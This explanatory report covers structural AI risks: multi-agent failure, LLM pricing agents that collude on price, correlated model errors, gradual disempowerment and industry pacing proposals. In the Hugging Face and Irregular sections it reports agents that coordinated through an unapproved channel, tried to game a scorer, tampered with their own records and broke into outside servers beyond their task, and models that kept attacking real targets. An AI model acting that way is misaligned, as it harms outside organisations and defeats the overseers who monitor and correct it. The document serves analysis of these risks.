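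If competition is shortening safety tests, we would expect a company to test for less time when a rival is about to launch and for longer when its lead grows, whereas automation should reduce testing time steadily whatever rivals do. One could check which explanation fits better using the start and end dates of testing for each model, a list of skipped tests, and competitors' launch dates. Companies do not routinely publish the first two, and the comparison between GPT-4 and o3 provides only two data points.

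Another way to look for the effect of competition is to compare what a company does alone with what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If he thinks the longer period is right, competition may explain why his company waits less than a quarter as long. But Anthropic may be trying out a short delay before adopting a longer one, Amodei may expect a law to apply to more dangerous models than today's, or he may be calling for a longer delay because that is easier than adopting one.

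The two columns of Anthropic's framework allow the same comparison, because the company asks more of the whole industry than it promises to do alone. In both cases, Anthropic has written that it would be more careful if other companies had to be too. These statements are better evidence of how competition affects one company than most of the lapses of 2025, which haste, poor organisation or indifference could also explain. They cannot show how xAI or Google would behave without competitors.

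## What can go wrong when many AI systems interact or fail together?

Structural risks can come from the decisions of people who run competing developers, but also from AI systems acting on one another without anyone deciding anything at the time. This matters more now that companies sell agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser or a terminal to take a series of actions towards a goal. What an agent does depends partly on the other agents it meets, which often belong to someone else.

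### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two self-driving cars swerve the same way while trying to avoid a collision. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. For example, two firms' purchasing agents might bid against each other for the same parts until neither firm can make a profit. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

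A developer that tests one model at a time can miss failures that arise when several interact. Two agents can come into conflict even when each does exactly what its owner wants, so testing whether each follows its owner's wishes would not reveal the problem. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can also add up when agents pass work along. If each of twenty agents in a chain introduces an error 1% of the time and none corrects the others, about 18% of the results will contain at least one error. A group may also be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. People can exploit this by combining models that each look safe in their own tests but are dangerous together. Hammond and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jones and others for this point.

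Developers could test agents in groups, as Hammond and colleagues recommend, but they would soon face practical limits. Twenty models can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before anyone varies the instructions or tools. A company also can't test its model with models that competitors haven't released yet.

When Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025, groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, so much of their list described future risks. Some of the best evidence since then concerns collusion.

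### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two AI agents set prices for two competing firms. Each agent ran on GPT-4, a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. Economists had already shown that simpler learning programs could arrive at high prices, but those programs needed long and costly training and competitors could exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them. A language model, by contrast, needs no extra training to start setting prices.

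In the simplest version of the experiment, each product costs 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the number of units that the first firm sells is

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

where the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. The formula for the second firm is the same with the prices swapped.

When both firms charge about 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, and each earns about 22 per round. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. Customers would pay 31% more and buy 73 units instead of 94. But if both firms are charging 1.92, either one can cut its price to about 1.66 and earn 41 in that round, while the other's profit falls to 20. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and as with the two developers earlier, the threat of retaliation over many rounds can stop them from undercutting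 each other. But here the public is better off if their cooperation breaks down.

The agents did not know the formula. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own firm's sales and profits, wrote plans for the next round and set a price. The agents could not message each other, and nobody told them that the competitor was a machine. Their instructions made the firm's long-run profit the top priority and did not mention colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars.

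Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions. In one, they told the agent not to do anything that undermined profitability. In the other, they encouraged it to try risky options and noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times and looked at the last 50 rounds. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions but much higher under the first, where they were sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose and the two firms together earned close to the maximum possible. Neither version looks like an instruction to overcharge customers, so a regulator who read them would have little reason to suspect overcharging.

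To find out why the agents avoided undercutting each other, Fish and colleagues first searched the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then returned the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it set the next price. Prices were substantially higher than without the change. This is good evidence that planning to avoid price wars raises prices, but such plans are probably only part of the explanation, since fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned a price war. The agents also behaved as if they were rewarding and punishing each other. When one cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the response faded over several rounds.

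The results held when the team added random noise, made the firms unequal, gave them different kinds of pricing agent and used GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The team ran these checks itself, but *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), by another group, offers some outside support from a different kind of market. In that study, firms chose how much of several goods to sell, and their agents divided the market between them. By September 2026 researchers were also looking for ways to prevent collusion, as in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

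This evidence does not show that shoppers are already paying more because of language models. The main experiment had two firms, no new competitors and no manager checking the prices. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a finding that profit margins grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing, but this may be because successful firms are quicker to adopt it.

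The experiment does show that a test of one model would miss problems that arise when several models interact. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the best of the models they tried at setting prices for a firm with no competitor. A developer that ran only that test would have concluded that the model was good at its job. Competition authorities would also struggle, because they usually look for an agreement between firms, and in this case there is none. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, has told firms that "'The model did it' is not compliance", which at least puts the burden on them to understand their pricing software.

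### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated on a test that OpenAI wanted them to work on alone. The test, a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, measured how well the company's models could exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes could fetch software from one shared store. OpenAI traces the agents' communication to May, when an agent in training could not reach a file it needed and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own.

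METR investigated the July events with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on 8 July, and that about 1,200 of them used a new message board in the store. By the end of 13 July, they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

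The agents on the board mostly had tasks they could not solve, so they looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model has solved. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that count as proof of success, but they assumed that the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject a code they had not earned. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their codes and passed. Instead, hundreds of them attacked another company, mainly to find clues about the scorer.

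METR thinks the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent would probably not have reached, even with a very long run. Some agents assigned work to others, and one of them issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that the others could learn from the result. After one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems and another reproduced it, hundreds stopped their own work and joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, even though agents recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. METR is less sure how much the coordination helped overall, because some of it may have distracted the agents and some ended in disputes.

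The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company and broke into an application belonging to a customer of a third company. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents four days later.

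### How much of the incident was structural?

Much of this was the failure of one company, OpenAI. It had given its agents a shared login for the store, which let them leave notes without exploiting any flaw. One of its teams noticed this message board in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm that led staff to an earlier round of ExploitGym tests, and the people on call decided there was no need to stop the round. In early July the agents' activity crashed the store, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the leaders of incident response still did not understand how important the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

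OpenAI also had not monitored every run that used tools. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. If OpenAI had monitored the other runs or heeded an earlier warning, it could well have prevented the attack. The incident therefore looks more like an accident at one developer than a structural risk, by the rough test given at the start.

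Other parts are harder to blame on OpenAI's carelessness. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool because that makes them faster, and it believes the agents extended this habit to channels it had not approved. The more serious kinds of unapproved communication became much more common during one of the training runs for the main model in the attack. OpenAI also trains models to persist with hard tasks. Customers want both persistence and teamwork, so OpenAI's competitors have the same reasons to train for them. A better-run company might have avoided this attack, but other companies would still face the same commercial pressure, much as the makers of self-driving cars did after Uber's crash.

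The incident also imposed an externality on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests but had to deal with the damage. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

OpenAI could at least end the incident by itself. It stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and locked away the main model. If the agents had belonged to five companies and communicated over the public internet, no single company could have done this, and each might have waited for another to act first. No one has reported a multi-company incident on a comparable scale, but preparedness frameworks are least suited to that kind of incident.

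OpenAI points out that the agents ran without the safeguards it gives customers. In its own experiments after the attack, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT reduced the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about OpenAI's products but less so about testing, where developers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do.

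The outside evidence is limited. OpenAI restricted METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR read came from 7 July or later. Fortune (2026) gives only the narrower dates. The account of May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. METR had three people at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and it says that when drafting and editing its report, it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. METR stands by its conclusions, which agree closely with OpenAI's for July.

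### When everyone relies on the same model

AI systems can fail together without exchanging messages. If they share a model, a supplier or a method, one fault can affect them all. An earlier section described this kind of correlated failure for developers who rely on the same safety method. It can matter even more for users, because they often serve as one another's backup.

Suppose ten hospitals in a city each depend on an AI system that fails on 1% of days, and the city can manage as long as no more than two hospitals are affected at once. If the failures are independent, three or more hospitals will be affected on the same day about once every 24 years, and the chance of all ten being affected on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or practically zero. If all ten use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, they will all be affected about once every 100 days. As with the ten developers earlier,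 the average number of failures is the same in both cases.

A shared cause can create most of this danger even if it accounts for only some of the failures. If it caused only a tenth of each hospital's failures, all ten hospitals would still fail together on about one day in a thousand.

No hospital could discover the problem from its own records, which would show a 1% failure rate either way. Each of the ten hospitals could sensibly test several models and buy the most reliable one, and all ten could end up with the same model. This is a structural risk in the strict sense because it can arise without a careless hospital or an unusually bad model. Hospitals could reduce the risk by buying different models, but only if those models make different mistakes.

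### Do different models make different mistakes?

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one set of tests, the figure was 97% for two related models from Meta, which is unsurprising. But it was 99.87% for a model from Google and one from the company Writer, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who used one to check the other would have thought they were independent.

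The same study found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Users tend to choose accurate models, so competition may push them towards systems that share weaknesses. Shared failures won't necessarily become more common overall, because better models also make fewer errors, but the remaining errors are harder to catch by asking another good model.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gave 37 models a test of more than 12,000 questions, most of them with ten possible answers. All 37 failed on 160 of the questions. If the models had picked their wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to such a question. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others.

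*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the pattern persisted. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could tell from the votes which model was right.

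These studies use exam questions, so they are an imperfect guide to how models fail at work. If the official answer to a question is wrong or the wording is misleading, good models will appear to share a mistake. Two models may also give the same wrong answer about the law but crash on different days because they run on different computers. The evidence is most relevant where people use models for judgement, such as screening job applicants or checking another model's work.

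Developers increasingly use models to check other models. OpenAI, for example, offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it had far more material than three people could read, so it searched the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The search missed some cases in which agents had tampered with their own records. METR thinks this was mostly because the tampering was complex, and there is no evidence that using the same model caused the misses. Still, searching with an unrelated model would have been a useful check.

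### Three developers and one testing firm

Developers also share suppliers, such as Irregular, which tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. By early August 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached the internet and broken into outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). When the programmer Simon Willison counted the companies that had reported such an attack, Google was not among them.

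After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. It identified three incidents, or about one in every 47,000 runs. CyberScoop reported that two of the three victims had not noticed the intrusion until someone contacted them. Anthropic later added a fourth incident and says that all four happened in tests built by one partner. In each, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it.

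OpenAI gives the same cause for its own incident with Irregular, which is separate from the attack on Hugging Face. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI says the fictional target in one test happened to share a name with a real website, and the model attacked the real site. One of Anthropic's incidents also involved a real company with the same name as a fictional target, so the same kind of mistake affected two competing developers.

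Meta's account depends the most on Irregular. Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a flaw in another company's service, and Meta said it learned of this only when Irregular told it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and promised a full retrospective.

Irregular acknowledged that it had "unintentionally" given models access to the internet, as CyberScoop reported, and stressed that none of the models had escaped from a sandbox. All four companies therefore agree about the cause, but they are less clear about how many separate mistakes there were. The Record notes that Irregular's post examined only one of Anthropic's incidents, and quotes a critic named Woodward as objecting that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The number of mistakes matters for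 prevention because one wrong setting is easy to correct, while several different errors would suggest that Irregular's way of building tests was at fault.

The developers also bear some responsibility. Each sent a model with its cyber safeguards reduced or off into someone else's test environment, and none appears to have checked independently that the environment was sealed. Anthropic looked into it only after an unrelated attack by OpenAI's agents. Hiring an outside tester was a careful choice for each developer, and preparedness frameworks encourage it. The danger arose because several developers relied on the same tester and assumed it had sealed the environment. Financial supervisors already worry about this kind of shared dependence among banks.

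Replacing Irregular would not be enough. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported attacks by models it was testing, including one by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Both organisations test powerful models with safeguards switched off, and a mistake in isolating such a test can have similar results wherever it happens. If more firms shared the work, one firm's mistake could affect fewer developers, but some of the work might go to less experienced firms.

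The models responded differently once they were on the internet. According to CyberScoop, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed signs of the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer, unreleased Anthropic model stopped when it decided that the target was real. One mistake by a supplier had exposed all three models, but it did harm only where the model's own judgement also failed. If developers can make that judgement reliable, they will have a second defence that does not depend on the tester.

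Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during pre-release tests. Common standards would probably prevent the simplest mistakes, including the one behind these attacks. They would also need regular outside checks, because a gap in a shared standard would expose every developer at once.

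## Can harm build up when every single decision is acceptable?

Structural harm might also build up through thousands of decisions that each look sensible at the time, without any incident like the attacks during Irregular's tests, which someone could discover and trace to a mistake. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government in this way, and might never get it back. The paper defines disempowerment as people no longer being able to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

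### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions serve people tolerably well at present. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people may matter more than deliberate steering, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

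Even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. States funded mainly by oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily.

The next premise is that AI could do most work better or more cheaply than people, which would reduce the need for people. It would also weaken people's deliberate control, since a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers. Competition then rewards whoever replaces people first. Finally, changes in one institution spread to the others, as when a company uses its profits to lobby the government and influence public opinion.

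Society as a whole can drift away from what people want even when every AI system does what its owner asks and no user is malicious.

### From a hammer factory to an election

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical hammer manufacturer that can buy robots to replace its factory workers and AI agents to run its office. Suppose a hammer costs $10 to make, including $6 in wages, and automation cuts the total to $7. The first firm to automate can charge $9 and earn $2 on each hammer. A competitor that keeps its staff would lose $1 per hammer at that price, so it has to automate or close.

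If most industries do the same, the tax base shifts from wages to profits. Suppose an economy produces 100, split into 60 of wages and 40 of profits, and the government taxes both at 30%. It collects 30, of which 18 comes from wages. Automation then doubles output to 200 but reduces wages to 40. The government now collects 60, of which 12 comes from wages. Its revenue has doubled, but the share that comes from wages has fallen from 60% to 20%.

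The second economy's government loses less revenue if it neglects workers. If bad schools and hospitals halved total wages without affecting profits, the first economy's government would lose 30% of its revenue, while the second's would lose 10%. Voters could still remove the second government, but it would have less financial reason to care about them between elections. If it had also automated its police and army, it would depend less on people being willing to enforce its orders.

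| Step | Why it looks acceptable | What a preparedness framework would notice |
|---|---|---|
| A firm replaces its workers | Hammers get cheaper | Nothing, unless the model also crosses a threshold for something else, such as cyberattack |
| Competitors follow | They would otherwise close | Nothing, because tests of a model do not cover its buyers' choices |
| Taxes come mainly from profits | Revenue rises | Nothing |
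| The government needs voters less | Each cut in services saves money | Possibly a model that manipulates voters, under Google DeepMind's category for harmful manipulation |

The thresholds for automating AI research come closest to detecting the first step, in which AI replaces people. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers could probably replace many other people too, but Anthropic set that threshold because of what faster AI progress might do. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" would exclude a slow loss of influence until it was too late to reverse.

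### Can one institution rescue another?

The government in this example could tax profits more heavily and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living when it no longer depended on their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". Kulveit complains in a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, that people answer worries about the economy by pointing to the state, worries about the state by pointing to culture, and worries about culture by pointing back to the other two. Each answer is reasonable, but all three institutions would be coming to need people less at the same time.

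Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems produced and passed on most of what people read and watch. A small early example, which has done little harm, is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

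Connections between institutions can also keep them healthy. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that people who keep their wealth will probably keep their cultural influence too, because they decide what to buy. He later asked why three institutions that start out serving people would not help one another keep doing so. Kulveit and colleagues show how institutions could instead make one another worse at serving people, but they do not estimate how strong this effect would be, and the argument depends heavily on its strength.

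### Christiano and Critch

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019), which he called "going out with a whimper". He expected machine learning to be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are not. For instance, a police force could use it to reduce reported crimes by discouraging complaints instead of preventing crime. People would correct such failures until the systems became too complex to understand. Christiano also described a sudden version, in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating once society cannot recover from their failure. He presented both as consequences of failing to make AI do what people intend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if individual systems follow instructions.

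Andrew Critch added the emphasis on competition with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need people. In one version, managers lose their jobs first. In another, engineers do, and in a third, banks automate to keep up. All three end the same way because the competitive pressure to produce is the same. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there whoever is in front and even if one person wanders off. His story clearly meets the rough test for structural risk, which is that changing one person's behaviour makes little difference.

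### Would the owners stay in charge?

Humanity as a whole need not lose income when wages disappear. In the hammer economy, profits rise from 40 to 160 and go to whoever owns the firms. Davidson argues that human owners could have AI invest for them and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned. He expects wealth and power to become much more concentrated, but sees little reason why the people at the top would lose control too. He guesses that a future in which everybody loses power, even though AI does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

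Kulveit answered in *Also very rough response* that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. Davidson replied that ownership already depends on this. Another participant pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. People who live only on investments or benefits are in the pensioner's position. The same participant noted that most Americans could not legally buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's public offering has since weakened that point, although being allowed to buy shares does little for people without savings.

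Kulveit also doubts that formal authority guarantees real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed. That history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, so the example is better evidence for Kulveit's claim that formal authority can outlast real power than for his account of gradual loss.

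Davidson thinks the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies could agree to stop before they lost control, especially with truthful AI advisers. They would meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One of the paper's defenders replied that these leaders would still have to agree on how to divide the gains. Some might also accept a bargain that made them rich for a century and left their AI in charge afterwards, which would pressure the rest to do the same.

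Davidson's argument makes the loss of all human control seem less likely, but even if he is right, most people outside the elite could still lose their influence, and a preparedness framework would be no better at detecting that. He also notes that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI is more competent and really serves them. The number of decisions AI makes therefore matters less than how many people lose influence and whether they can take it back.

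### Rivals, voters and time

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen expects many people to own AI because companies can already copy good models cheaply. He observes that a person would have almost no power if the rest of society united against him, but this seldom matters because societies rarely unite that way. He thinks AI systems in China and America are likewise unlikely to conspire against humanity.

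Rivalry makes it harder for one group to seize control. But the hammer firms replaced their workers without conspiring, and more firms would only have increased the pressure to do so. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's resilience to having many institutions that fail for different reasons. Cowen's checks and balances will offer less protection if all the rivals have the same reason to stop needing people.

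Public opposition is a more serious difficulty for the argument. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises these scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Workers who expect to lose their jobs can organise, vote and go to court while they still have some power. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. These reactions make a smooth decline less plausible, though they do not show that the conflict would end well for the workers.

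Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, for example by requiring human oversight of important decisions or taxing income from AI. They expect such limits to delay harm at best, because firms will look for ways around them and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that do not. Courts may also have trouble intervening. In Critch's story, antitrust law is based on what consumers pay, so companies that sell cheap goods do not violate it.

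Davidson would leave much of the work until later, because people will have time to understand a slow problem and better AI to help solve it. But people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes it harder to go back. Kulveit adds that weaker AI will have changed institutions long before anyone has a trustworthy superhuman adviser.

Nobody knows how long the process would take. Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable of their own, but they quote Critch's personal estimate, made in 2024, of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over control and die out as a result. Critch places most of that risk between 2030 and 2040.

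### What the data show so far

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That is rapid growth, but most firms still do not report using AI. The figure is also a poor measure of AI's influence, because a firm that uses AI to draft letters counts the same as one that lets it choose whom to hire.

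*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but it did not find that AI was putting people out of work across the economy. The gap fits the first step of the hammer example, in which firms need fewer people for certain tasks. It could also have other causes, such as weak hiring in the industries where those jobs are concentrated. Even if AI caused the gap, that would be far from showing that a government no longer needs its voters.

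In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Good employment figures and healthy wages today are therefore consistent with their warning being either right or wrong. The argument is hard to test before the harm is well advanced, which should limit anyone's confidence in it.

Employment figures can also miss a loss of influence among people who still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. A person on such a team would count as employed even if she approved everything the AI proposed.

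### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that many such proposals don't distinguish uses of AI that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. For example, a programmer who has AI write all her code may have more control over her work than before. The post suggests interviewing users in addition to counting them.

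Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how many people belong to the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. Suppose a five-member committee decides by majority and gives two seats to AI systems that always vote together. The AI systems then need only one person's vote to outvote the other two people. If a third seat goes to an AI system that votes with them, they can settle decisions without any human votes.

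That count would miss what Boudreaux considers the subtlest danger. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he explains that AI can control a decision without a vote if it chooses which options people see. If AI reduces 200 job applicants to three, an all-human committee still makes the final choice but never hears of the other 197. Boudreaux would also measure how often people override AI and how long they have to decide. Even these measures are ambiguous. For example, people may rarely override AI because it is usually right.

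How to measure human power mathematically is also unsettled. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several measures of one person's power. One averages how well the person could do under many possible goals, so it gives a high score to someone who receives a generous income whatever she does. Another measures how much her actions can affect the future, but not whether she can get anything she wants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human influence, to 1, for strong influence, and acknowledges that a single number does not show how that influence is distributed among people.

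Moon and Boudreaux's other recommendation, which is easier to put into practice, is that organisations check whether they could return decisions to people. This requires keeping staff who know how to make those decisions. A hospital could have its doctors work without AI for one day a month and record what they could no longer do. If the list grew every year, the hospital would know it was losing the ability to return decisions to its doctors, even if its patients were doing better than ever.

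## Could the developers agree among themselves to slow down?

A developer that slows down alone may be overtaken by a rival. During 2026, several people inside and outside the AI companies therefore called on the leading developers to slow down together, so that safety work could keep up with what the models can do. Supporters call this pacing.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement.

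### What an agreement would need

Suppose developers A and B agree to stop before their models become too capable to monitor. They need a shared measure of capability, or A could honestly believe it is below the limit while B believes A has passed it. They also need to agree on the level that triggers a stop and on what a developer must show before it can continue. Somebody also has to check that both comply, because training runs are secret.

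They also need a penalty for cheating. In the assurance game described earlier, the threat that B will start again if an inspector catches A cheating may be enough, but in the prisoner's dilemma they would need something like a fine.

Finally, the agreement has to cover enough developers. If the members pause for six months, a company outside the agreement that was three months behind them will be three months ahead when they resume. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI. On that estimate, American companies could pause alone for a few months and keep their lead, but probably not for a year.

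### What people have proposed

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees cannot commit their companies to an agreement, but the phrase caught on, and five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California used it on 3 September in the most direct request to the companies. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all the leading developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The developers would negotiate it, third parties would be able to verify it, and the companies would keep working together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. The lawmakers did not want the framework to replace legislation, but they turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments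 could act.

Nine days later, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend the time on alignment.

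Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development and said that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Musk also thought that research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. An agreement that limited only releases would miss much of the danger, because the main model in the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased and a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

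On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company agrees to four layers of oversight: controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Each also agrees to make sure its models do not break into other people's systems.

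These promises are useful, but as in a preparedness framework, each company supervises its own models. The promises set no shared limit on capability or pace. The companies' main joint promise is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes this promise and reports that there is no common auditor or single method of testing.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to define a limit. He argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should promise not to pass a certain level of a measure called perplexity until they can monitor their models better. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included this idea in a broader proposal (summarized in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI now wants limits on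 how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

| Proposal | Measure | Trigger | Verification | Penalty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State lawmakers, 3 September | Left to the developers | Left to the developers | Third parties | None agreed | All leading developers, if they accept |
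| Amodei's second step, 12 September | Several candidates, such as tested abilities or training compute | Levels not yet agreed | Embedded evaluators | None agreed | Leading developers in democratic countries |
| White House Accord, 29 September | No common one | None | An outside auditor for each company | None in law | Six companies |
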